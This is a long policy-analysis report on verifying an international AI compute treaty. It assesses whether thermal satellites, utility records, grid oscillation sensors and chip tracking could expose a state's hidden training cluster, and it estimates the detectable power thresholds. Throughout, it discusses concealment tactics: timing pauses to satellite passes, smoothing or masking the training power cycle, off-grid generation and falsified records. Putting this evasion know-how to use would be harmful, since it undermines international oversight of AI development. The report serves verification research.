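Building 326 shows why a hot roof should not be treated as proof of activity. By 1994 operators had shut down 85 to 90 percent of the stages in that building, but its roof was still 17.7°C warmer than the surroundings. The roof was 4°C cooler than building 333's, compared with less than 1°C cooler in 1991, which is consistent with the shutdown. But about 2°C of that difference could have come from the way the supplier processed the image, and uneven wind or a change in the roof's emissivity could also have contributed. Bernstein therefore did not claim that the images proved the shutdown.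 He also had no image of an idle plant, so he had to calculate how much of the warmth came from the machines.

Bernstein concluded that thermal images could help decide when to send inspectors, prepare them for a visit and reduce the number of visits. He did not think the images could verify a treaty by themselves, partly because a plant's owner could add insulation, change the roof's emissivity or move the heat to another part of the site.

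A data center would be harder to detect than a diffusion plant that uses the same power, because its operators keep the air cool enough for the servers, while the plant's process areas have to stay hot. With outdoor air at 15°C, Bernstein's model gives an excess roof temperature of 11°C for the diffusion plant and 5°C for the data center.

The smaller reference sites also cover too little ground. China's Lanzhou plant used up to 86 MW in a building that Zhang measured at about 600 by 60 meters. He thought Landsat-5 could have difficulty detecting its roof, and Bernstein called the plant "barely visible". The 17 MW site would use a fifth as much power. Bernstein suggests ten pixels as a rough minimum for detecting a running plant. On today's Landsat, ten pixels cover 100,000 square meters, enough floor space for 100 to 340 MW of 12nm chips at the building densities estimated earlier. The 17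 MW site would cover at most two pixels, and the 1.7 GW site at least 50.

### What happened when enrichment became efficient

Gas centrifuges separate the isotopes by spinning the gas. According to Bernstein, a centrifuge plant needs about a tenth of the energy and roof area of a diffusion plant with the same output. Such a plant would fill no more than one Landsat-5 pixel, so he considered diffusion plants the only enrichment plants that commercial thermal satellites could monitor.

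Energy use and roof area fall by the same factor, so a centrifuge plant should use about as much power per square meter as a diffusion plant. On these figures alone, higher efficiency makes the warm area smaller but not cooler. Zhang was more pessimistic about detection. He calculated that a satellite would need 20-meter pixels and a sensitivity of 0.1°C to detect a working centrifuge plant, which implies that its roof would also be much cooler. He added that centrifuge plants need no cooling towers.

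An evader who used 28nm chips instead of H100s would need about ten times as much electricity for the same training run, but the site's power would still depend mainly on the size of the run. For the 10^25 run, facility power would rise from 3.3 MW to 33 MW. That is less than half of what the Lanzhou diffusion plant used at full capacity, so the run would still not have the thermal signature of a diffusion plant.

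### Sharper images from newer satellites

Thermal satellites have improved greatly since those studies. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. SatVu reports that the image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and which parts of the site were active.

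SatVu did not name the site's owner, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that Riot Platforms has a mine in Rockdale that uses 700 MW. The article says the image probably dates from 2023, because SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed that December. The image therefore shows what the camera could do, but SatVu could not have used that camera to watch the site in 2025.

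SatVu now has a working replacement satellite. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *HOTSAT-2* gives the launch date as March 30, 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in June. The satellite crosses the equator around local noon and midnight. Midnight images are more useful for detecting waste heat because sunlight isn't heating the roofs or reflecting off them into the sensor.

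HotSat-2's 3.5-meter pixels almost eliminate the averaging that hides small sites from Landsat. A 30-square-meter chiller would cover two or three pixels, and the row of 17 at the middle site would cover about 40. HotSat-2 could probably detect that row and the pair at the 1.7 MW site while they were running, since the chillers would be roughly 10°C warmer than their surroundings. However, an analyst could not tell from the heat whether they were cooling AI chips or frozen food.

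The Rockdale image is weak evidence about small or disguised sites. The mine uses about 40 times as much power as the middle reference site, nobody was hiding it, and SatVu sells the images. SatVu has not published a blind test of whether analysts can tell running sites from idle ones.

Coverage may also improve soon. SatVu plans eight satellites. In September, Hydrosat, another thermal-imaging company, announced Osiris, a constellation that would combine high-resolution thermal images with broad coverage and daily visits (Hydrosat, 2026). *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes a second program, Nyktòs, for government surveillance. Daily visits would make it much easier to find cloudless nights during a 100-day run, but both Hydrosat programs are still plans.

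### Do data centers warm the land around them?

If waste heat warmed the surrounding land, inspectors could look for a large warm area instead of a few hot machines. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) reports such warming around data centers outside dense cities. It uses surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors, on a 500-meter grid, from 2004 to 2024, and compares the temperature when each site started operating with the site's average over the previous five years. The land was 2.07°C warmer on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1°C, and the warming extended up to 10 kilometers away.

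Most of the sites in the study were around 10 to 20 MW, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. If the sites' waste heat caused the warming, even coarse satellite data might help reveal the 17 MW site.

But data centers of that size don't produce enough heat. The blogger Andy Masley calculated that if a 100 MW data center spread all its heat evenly over the ground within 1.6 kilometers, each square meter would receive 12.5 watts. Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree they warm, so the ground would warm by about 1°C, less than the 1.5°C in the study's results at that distance. In reality, most of the heat rises and blows away. Masley estimates that 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C. The same calculation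 for a 17 MW site gives less than 0.01°C.

Masley and Judge both attribute the warming to the buildings themselves. On a sunny day, roofs and pavement can be 20°C warmer than the grass they replaced. Covering a tenth of a MODIS grid cell with them would raise the cell's average temperature by 2°C, even with no servers running. Development elsewhere in the area could explain the warming farther away.

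Masley acknowledges a weakness in this explanation. The temperature jumps when a data center opens, but roofs and parking lots appear earlier, during construction. He suspects the opening dates in the data are imprecise. A sudden jump doesn't fit waste heat well either, because operators usually fill a data center with servers gradually. The smallest change was an increase of 0.3°C, which is also odd, since ordinary weather should have made some sites cooler than their five-year average. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the data centers with warehouses built at the same time, which would have been a direct way to separate the two causes.

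If the buildings themselves cause the warming, it would not help inspectors find a cluster. A new warehouse would warm the land in the same way, and a cluster installed in an existing building would add almost no warming.

The Arizona State University study measured the effect of waste heat more directly. Researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four sites near Phoenix, from a 36 MW building to a 169 MW campus, and compared the air upwind and downwind. The downwind air was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and up to 2.2°C warmer at most. They could detect the difference up to about 500 meters away. Inspectors could do the same around a suspected building, but they would need permission to drive there. A satellite that measures surface temperatures could not replace the cars, because they measure air temperature.

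### Confirming a known site and finding an unknown one

Thermal images are most useful when inspectors have a particular building and a claim to test. If a state declared that it had shut down a data center or that a warehouse was empty, warm chillers there on a winter night would be a good reason to demand a visit. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) gives an example from another industry, in which SatVu already knew where the facility was and what it made. HotSat-2 recorded activity at Cuba's Hermanos Díaz refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude.

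Even at a known site, an evader could try to hide the heat by pausing the chips for an hour at each daytime Landsat pass. Landsat's schedule is public, and the pauses would take up only about 12 hours of a 100-day run. The chillers would cool quickly, although a heavy roof would take longer. Timing the pauses would be harder with commercial satellites, whose customers can choose when to photograph a site, and harder still with secret government satellites.

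Searching a whole country would take much more work. China covers 9.6 million square kilometers, or about 960 million Landsat pixels, but those pixels are too coarse for the two smaller sites. At 3.5 meters, the same area takes about 780 billion pixels. Software could pick out the hot spots, but they would include steelworks, refineries, chemical plants and refrigerated warehouses. Many of these run day and night, so a steady heat signal would not be enough to identify a training run. None of the studies described here involved searching for an unknown data center among such sites.

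Zhang expected the same difficulty with secret nuclear plants. He proposed using other information to narrow the search before ordering satellite images, and sending inspectors to determine what a suspicious site was being used for. Inspectors would hardly need such information to find the 1.7 GW site, because its size and cooling equipment would already have drawn attention. For a site of 17 MW or less, they would usually need a tip, a purchase record or an unexplained electricity connection before they could learn much from a thermal image.

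## Would electricity records and grid measurements give it away?

Anyone able to count power lines and power stations, including a foreign government, would have a good chance of noticing the 1.7 GW site. The 17 MW site would appear in its utility's records as a large, steady customer, and a fast meter on its supply cable could probably show that it was training a model. But a state hiding the site would control both the records and the cable. The 1.7 MW site would be hard to distinguish from a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, even for an inspector with the utility's files.

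### Who holds the data

A new customer drawing 17 MW has to ask the utility for a connection, and engineers then check whether the local lines and transformers can carry the load. Once the site is connected, the utility meters and bills its electricity use. These records are the most direct evidence of a hidden cluster and the hardest for an outsider to obtain.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Could a foreign inspector get it if the state is hiding the site? |
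|---|---|---|
| Connection requests, bills, meter readings | The utility and its government | Only through a treaty right, a leak or espionage, and the state could falsify them |
| Fast readings from the site's supply cable | Whoever installs the meter | Only after finding the site and gaining entry |
| Voltage and harmonics nearby | The grid operator, or anyone with a sensor in the district | Sometimes |
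| Frequency of the whole grid | The grid operator, or anyone with a wall socket | Yes, for example from an embassy |
| Power stations and transmission lines | Their operators, and anyone with satellite images | Partly |

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could either steal grid data or install their own measuring devices. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. That comparison is too coarse to find a data center. Even the 10^27 run would use only about 4 TWh, or 0.04 percent of the roughly 10,000 TWh that China uses in a year.

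### How training looks on a meter

A training run's electricity use is high and nearly constant over days. Offices and shops use less electricity at night, but a cluster runs around the clock because idle chips waste money and time. The 17 MW site would use about 410 MWh a day for 100 days. A utility could see this in ordinary meter data, typically recorded every 15 to 60 minutes.

The cluster's power draw varies widely over seconds because the chips in a large training run work in lockstep. Each chip processes its share of the training data, then all of them stop to exchange results and update the model before the next step. A chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating and much less while waiting, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls as thousands of chips start and stop together.

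*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes these swings using measurements from a large training job on H100 servers. Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA did the research to prevent damage to the grid. Most of the variation occurred between 0.2 and 3 Hz, and the largest jobs can produce swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts. Inference doesn't create a similar pattern because the chips are not all working on the same step, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). An inspector could therefore use the swings to learn what a data center is doing, as well as how much power it uses.

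A billing meter would not show these cycles because each 15-minute average covers hundreds of them. The inspector needs a faster meter in the right place.

### How close the sensor has to be

The best results come from sensors placed very close to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. Five seconds of data were enough to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. A detector that had not been trained on the disguise being tested still caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth in 48 to 88 percent of recordings, and in at least 98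 percent with a further test. This method requires access to the hardware, so it could help verify a declared site but could not find a secret one.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put a single sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They wanted to catch people misusing scientific computers, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Their software learned the power patterns of ten scientific programs and recognized six of them reliably when each ran alone. It easily mixed up programs whose power draw was steady. Accuracy fell as more programs shared the rack, although one demanding program remained recognizable among ten others. The servers used ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and nobody tried to deceive the system.

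A treaty inspector would more likely have a meter where the supply cable enters the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this case with simulated data. Their software looks for the repeating cycle of training and tracks it as its timing drifts, as happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If inspectors treated every five-minute recording separately, that rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site.

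Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only one worked well, concealing training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small training experiments, this method required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, the 17 MW site would need 33 to 62 MW to finish on time, which would make it easier to find by other means.

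These results are promising, but no one has yet repeated them at a real data center. The detector responds to any load with a similar rhythm, so some industrial equipment could set it off. It also searches for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and a cluster of old chips might cycle more slowly. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) over 14.8 days, mostly in batches of 3.2 million tokens, so each step took roughly 14 seconds (0.07 Hz). An inspector could search for slower cycles by analyzing longer stretches of data. However, GPT-3's chips also drew close to their rated power on average, which leaves little room for long or deep dips.

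Smoothing is a more serious problem for inspectors, because honest operators want it too. Utilities limit how quickly a large customer may change its demand, and Choukse and colleagues recommend several ways to comply. Newer NVIDIA chips can keep drawing power while they wait. In a simulation that held the chips at 90 percent of their maximum power, a training job used 10.5 percent more energy. Batteries in the racks can also smooth demand, without wasting electricity. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough energy storage would erase the signal completely. If most data centers adopt such measures, a smooth load won't be suspicious.

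### Signals that travel through the grid

Sensors farther away pick up weaker signals, but some can be installed without the state's permission. Alternating current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, and this frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. It falls slightly when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. A sensor plugged into an embassy's wall socket can therefore record disturbances that began hundreds of kilometers away.

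A power swing has to be large to be detected from far away. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW, and instruments recorded it as far away as New England. Kimpson and colleagues model a cluster's power as falling by roughly a quarter each time the chips wait. At that ratio, the swings would be about 400 MW at the largest reference site, 4 MW at the middle one and 0.4 MW at the smallest. Instruments across a whole grid could detect the 400 MW swings. The 4 MW swings are a fiftieth the size of the Florida oscillation, and would probably be lost among the ordinary changes in demand on a grid that carries hundreds of thousands of megawatts.

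*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) found in simulations that data centers whose demand varied about once a second could set distant groups of generators swinging against each other. The effect grew with the data centers' share of total demand. A state that ran a 1.7 GW cluster without smoothing its demand would risk damaging its own grid, so it would have reason to smooth it even if it had nothing to hide.

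Detecting an oscillation is easier than locating its source. Grid operators use phasor measurement units, instruments that record voltage and current with precise time stamps. *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) describes a way to identify the power plant or customer responsible, using instruments installed where large facilities join the grid. Such instruments are already common. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) cites work by Mishra and colleagues on a real case, in which a data center caused 14.7 Hz oscillations. But the instruments belong to the grid operator, and the method chooses only among facilities that already have one. An embassy with a single sensor could learn that something on the grid was oscillating, but could not locate the source.

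Voltage changes are more local. NVIDIA notes that sudden changes in a data center's demand can cause spikes or sags in other customers' supply. A sensor in a nearby building might detect these, which would help an inspector who already suspected a particular district. Harmonics, which are distortions of the current's smooth wave at multiples of its frequency, are less useful. They come from the electronics that convert alternating current into direct current, which every data center, cryptocurrency mine and modern factory uses.

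### The loads it would hide among

If inspectors obtained the utility's meter data, they could list every customer with a high, flat load, but they would still have to work out which one was the cluster.

| Reference run on 12nm chips | Load | Customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 MW | Hospitals, large hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, thousands of data centers |
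| 10^25 FLOP | 17 MW | Paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines, hundreds of data centers |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 GW | The largest aluminum smelters and AI campuses |

Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. Adding the low ends and the high ends of their ranges for these two groups gives 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, and warned that they had probably missed many in China and many that companies run for themselves.

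There are more large data centers now. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more planned. Those companies account for only 48 percent of the world's data center capacity. Synergy gives no minimum size in megawatts, but if most of the 1,360 sites exceed 10 MW, as is usual for such companies, the worldwide total is probably above the top of the 2023 range.

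Industry adds many more candidates. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws 800 MW day and night. The 17 MW site would use 2 percent of that. A cluster could even take over a closed factory's grid connection, as cryptocurrency miners have done openly. Two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, can each require up to 500 MW, according to EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). (EIA is the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency.)

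Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but could not tell from its size alone that it was being used for AI. If nobody is hiding the site, they consider power monitoring effective at around 100 MW and only partly effective at 1 to 10 MW. If the operator is actively hiding the site, they expect monitoring to be partly effective at 100 MW and to fail below that. Their analysis assumes that the utility cooperates.

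### What illegal and unlisted mines show

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest real-world test of whether electricity records and grid measurements would reveal a hidden cluster, because miners run thousands of specialized chips around the clock in ordinary buildings, and some have strong reasons to hide.

The US government struggled to measure Bitcoin mining's electricity use even though the industry was operating legally and did little to hide. The EIA estimated that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, and attributed the difficulty partly to finding the mines among millions of electricity customers. It compiled a list of 137 mines from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and miners' replies to members of Congress. It could establish the maximum power of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each, and had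 both location and capacity for only 52.

The agency planned a mandatory survey but abandoned the emergency data collection. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as something the federal government could do. Local utilities must have known about many of these customers because they billed them, but nobody had combined their billing records in a way that would identify miners.

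Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had a financial reason to search for illegal crypto miners because they bypassed their meters. *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (The Block, 2025) reports that the utility identified 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of about $1.1 billion. The utility has since turned to smart meters and a database of suspects. *RM5bil lost to power theft* (Khoo and Yunus) gives a later total of 14,489 premises, but only 77 formal investigations.

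At roughly 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.1 billion would buy about 220 MW throughout that period, 13 times the power of the middle reference site. However, the miners had divided this load among thousands of small premises. According to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. A modern mining machine draws around 3 kilowatts, so the average raid found about 75 kilowatts of equipment. Utilities can evidently find loads far smaller than any of the reference runs.

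Malaysian officers searching for illegal Bitcoin mines had advantages that a foreign inspector would lack. The miners were stealing electricity, so the utility could look for places where it delivered more than it billed, whereas a state-run cluster would pay its bills or have the utility's help. The officers could also go wherever they liked. *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025) describes drones used to look for unusual heat, handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use, and neighbors who complained about strange birdsong, which miners were playing from a recording to cover the noise of their machines. Nobody knows how many mines the campaign missed, so its results can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

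China's experience shows how much computing can continue under a ban. The government outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group that tracks Bitcoin, put China's share of world mining at 44 percent in May of that year, zero in July, 22 percent in September and 21 percent in January 2022. Reuters reported a share of about 14 percent in late 2025.

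Cambridge's central estimate is that Bitcoin mining worldwide used 120 TWh in 2023, an average of 13.7 GW. If China still had 21 percent of the world's mining, its miners were using about 2.9 GW, with a range of 1.6 to 5.8 GW given the uncertainty in the world total. That is at least as much as the largest reference run would use, even though the Chinese government had banned mining and controlled the grid companies.

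The comparison has limits. The Chinese miners could spread their machines over many places because mining machines hardly need to communicate, whereas a training run needs fast links between its chips and is much harder to split up. Some local officials may also have preferred not to look. The estimates of China's share came from the internet addresses miners used when joining shared mining pools, not from electricity data. Miners can disguise those addresses, which may explain why the estimated share suddenly dropped to zero. A secret AI cluster would have no reason to connect to anything like a mining pool, so outsiders would not have even that clue.

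Officials can falsify electricity records. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for corruption and for abusing his power to support a cryptocurrency mining company. Chinese state television reported that the company had used about a tenth of the electricity in the city of Fuzhou, and that Xiao had told staff to falsify statistics and reclassify the electricity use. He did this before the national ban on mining, and against central government policy. A national government could falsify records more easily.

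### Working backward from power stations and lines

An outsider who can't read the meters can try to work out where the electricity goes, as the CIA did during the Cold War. In 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* printed a photograph of the Sverdlovsk control room for the power grid of the Urals, a region with several secret nuclear sites. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA analyst, describes in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967) how Charles Reeves, an electricity expert from Boston Edison, used the diagram on the control room's wall to reconstruct the network.

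Reeves combined the photograph with Soviet newspapers, technical journals, travelers' reports and the accounts of returned prisoners to estimate how much power reached the nuclear sites, which included a gaseous diffusion plant. A U-2 spy plane photographed the area in July 1959, and the CIA could then compare the pictures with his reconstruction.

This is good evidence that outsiders can trace a very large load through a closed country's grid, but weaker evidence that they can trace a small one. The CIA already suspected nuclear work in the region, and diffusion plants used about as much electricity as a big city. A 10 percent error in an estimate of 1,000 MW is 100 MW, six times the power of the middle reference site.

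The same work on a 1.7 GW site would be easier today because analysts have satellite images of power lines and stations. They could follow the site's high-voltage lines and check whether anything else in the area could use that much electricity. The 17 MW site's connection, however, would look like a factory's.

A rise in a power station's output or on-site use can also be a clue. At five small US plants where cryptocurrency miners had set up, the EIA found that combined output rose sharply from 2021 and that the plants used a growing share of it on site. But the agency learned which plants to examine from press articles and company reports, and US law requires nearly every power station to report its output. Without those sources, a foreign analyst would have to rely on smoke, vapor and heat to notice that an underused plant had become busy.

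### Generating power on site

A state could avoid the public grid altogether by generating the cluster's power on site, behind the meter. Inspectors would then have no utility records to obtain and no disturbance in grid frequency or voltage to measure. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any scale.

But generators also leave evidence, starting with their fuel. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 100,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day to supply 17 MW. If it burned diesel, it would need about 100,000 liters a day, or three to four full tanker trucks. The 1.7 MW site would need one truck every three days, which few people would notice. The 1.7 GW site, even with a modern power plant that is 55 percent efficient, would burn more than 7 million cubic meters of gas a day and would need a major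 pipeline.

On-site generation also adds heat. At 40 percent efficiency, an engine gives off 1.5 MW of waste heat for every megawatt of electricity, so the 17 MW site would release about 42 MW in total instead of 17. Much of the extra heat leaves through exhaust stacks at several hundred degrees, far hotter than a data center's chillers. A sharp thermal image would be more likely to show the stacks than the chillers, although many factories also have boilers and engines with hot stacks.

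Hydroelectric dams and nuclear reactors avoid the fuel deliveries and the exhaust. A cluster beside an existing power station could draw power before it reaches the public grid, which Wasil and colleagues list as one way to evade energy monitoring. 17 MW is less than 2 percent of a 1,000 MW station's output, and stations already use several percent to run their own pumps and fans.

Large private power plants are also becoming more common. More than a third of the gas-fired capacity under development in the US would supply data centers directly, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Betting big on data centers* (2026). Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest data centers proposed in the first half of 2026 still included fully off-grid power. An analyst who sees gas turbines beside a large windowless building will therefore have more innocent explanations to rule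 out.

Global Energy Monitor keeps a worldwide catalog of oil and gas plants, which an inspector could use to check for undeclared plants. It covers plants of at least 50 MW, or at least 20 MW in the European Union and the UK. A power plant for the largest reference run would be more than 30 times the 50 MW minimum, but one for the 17 MW site would be too small to be listed, even in the EU or the UK.

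Running without the grid also creates practical problems. Power Magazine reports that fuel is expensive for isolated plants and that the rapid power swings of AI training wear out their turbines. A large grid spreads those swings over hundreds of generators, while an isolated site has only a few. An evader would have to smooth the load with batteries or extra electricity use, or accept breakdowns that interrupt the run. A government might well accept these problems, but it would have to obtain generators, spare parts and batteries as well as chips, and each purchase could leave a record with a supplier.

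## How much computing could stay hidden despite all this?

A state that disguised its data center would have a good chance of hiding 10 MW, and researchers can't rule out that it could hide as much as 100 MW. A 10 MW site filled with mature-node chips would have the computing power of roughly 500 to 3,500 H100s, and a 100 MW site ten times as much. The 10 MW site could finish the 10^24 run within two months on any of these chips, and the 10^25 run in two to 18 months, depending on the chip. The 100 MW site would need nearly two years for the 10^27 run, even with the best of these chips.

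### The combined detection limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a treaty into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored data centers from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored data centers, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become impractical first as the computing needed for a violation falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to check. Monitoring a declared site doesn't get harder in the same way, because inspectors can watch each chip and cut the power as a last resort.

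If nobody is hiding the site, they consider detection mostly possible down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. If the operator is hiding it, they can't rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They judge that satellites, aircraft and power monitoring would each be only partly effective at detecting a disguised site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that none would detect one of 10,000.

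Both limits are uncertain. The lower limit is based on a single analysis, the test of Clymer's building classifier. The upper limit is a judgment, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that nobody has studied active concealment in much depth.

Counting chips gives a separate, looser limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, the most that a hidden cluster could contain.

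But this limit doesn't apply to chips from an unmonitored mature-node factory, because they would never have been counted. Koopmanschap and Barten also reason that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement begins, since no new chips could reach an unmonitored site afterwards. If a mature-node factory kept producing AI chips in secret, inspectors would have to keep searching.

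Other methods would help more late in a search than early on. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so intercepted communications would reveal little. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but only if someone places them near the site.

Several weak detection methods can together make a hidden site likely to be found. Baker and colleagues, whose proposal is one of eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, argue that six layers of verification could together be enough even if some failed. For example, three independent methods that each had a 40 percent chance of finding a site would together have a 78 percent chance. However, the methods described so far are not fully independent. A good disguise would weaken both satellite photographs and thermal images, and a government that controlled the utility could falsify both the bills and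 the grid measurements. Informants and purchase records would add more to the chance of detection, because neither depends on what the building looks like.

### From megawatts to computing

Satellites, thermal cameras and electricity meters respond to a site's power and heat, not to its computing. A detection limit is therefore really a limit in megawatts, and the less efficient the chips are, the less computing fits under it:

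hidden H100-equivalents = facility power ÷ (power per H100 × energy penalty)

The energy penalty is the electricity a chip needs for each useful operation, as a multiple of what an H100 needs. Koopmanschap and Barten round the power per H100 to 1 kW. The figures used earlier give 1.4 kW, including the server, network and cooling. James Teague and colleagues estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each. At 1.4 kW each, about 7,000 H100s can run on 10 MW.

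The table uses penalties of 2, 5 and 15. A penalty of 2 is the best plausible result for 16nm to 12nm chips. A penalty of 5 is the best plausible result for 28nm chips, and is about what the V100s that trained GPT-3 had. A penalty of 15 is a pessimistic value for 28nm chips.

| Facility power | Energy penalty | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1 (H100) | 7,000 | 3 days | 33 days | 9 years |
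| 10 MW | 2 | 3,500 | 7 days | 66 days | 18 years |
| 10 MW | 5 | 1,400 | 17 days | 170 days | 45 years |
| 10 MW | 15 | 470 | 50 days | 500 days | 140 years |
| 100 MW | 1 (H100) | 70,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 330 days |
| 100 MW | 2 | 35,000 | 16 hours | 7 days | 1.8 years |
| 100 MW | 5 | 14,000 | 40 hours | 17 days | 4.5 years |
| 100 MW | 15 | 4,700 | 5 days | 50 days | 14 years |

Using older chips makes little difference to whether the 10^24 run could be hidden. Even the worst of them could finish it in 50 days at a site that satellites might miss, which would break the strictest proposed ban. But no chip in the table could finish the 10^27 run at a 10 MW site in a useful time.

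The penalty matters most at intermediate power levels. At 10 MW, the 10^25 run takes one month or 16, depending on the penalty. At 100 MW, the penalty determines whether the 10^27 run takes less than a year, which a determined government might attempt, or so long that better algorithms would overtake the model before training finished.

A longer run also gives inspectors more time to find the site. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden site had a 3 percent chance of exposure each month. A 10^25 run at a 10 MW site would have a 6 percent chance of being exposed if the penalty were 2, and a 39 percent chance if it were 15. The total risk would be higher, because the state would also have to build the site and run experiments before the main run.

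An evader with smuggled modern chips would not need this extra electricity. The newest 3nm chips probably need about half as much electricity as an H100 for the same work, so 10 MW of them would do the work of about 14,000 H100s. Old chips' extra electricity use therefore helps inspectors only if they also keep track of modern chips.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because new training methods could let many small sites work together as if they were one. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

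Most of this reasoning also applies to mature-node chips, but their supply chain is broad. If inspectors can't track the chips from the factory, they have to look for the buildings that house them instead, which Scher and Thiergart consider the weaker method.

One way to establish where chips are is for inspectors to visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Another is for each chip to prove its location remotely. Servers in several places send the chip a message, and it signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. But if someone extracted the key, another machine near the server could reply while the chip was elsewhere.

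Remote location checks are at an early stage. NVIDIA wants smaller cloud companies outside the US to verify where their chips are, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but NVIDIA has not given a start date. Its tool covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. CSET estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which could show that a chip had left the country but not which building it was in. A state that designed its own chips would leave the feature out.

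Without such controls, large numbers of chips can go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export rules. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing in China. Indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

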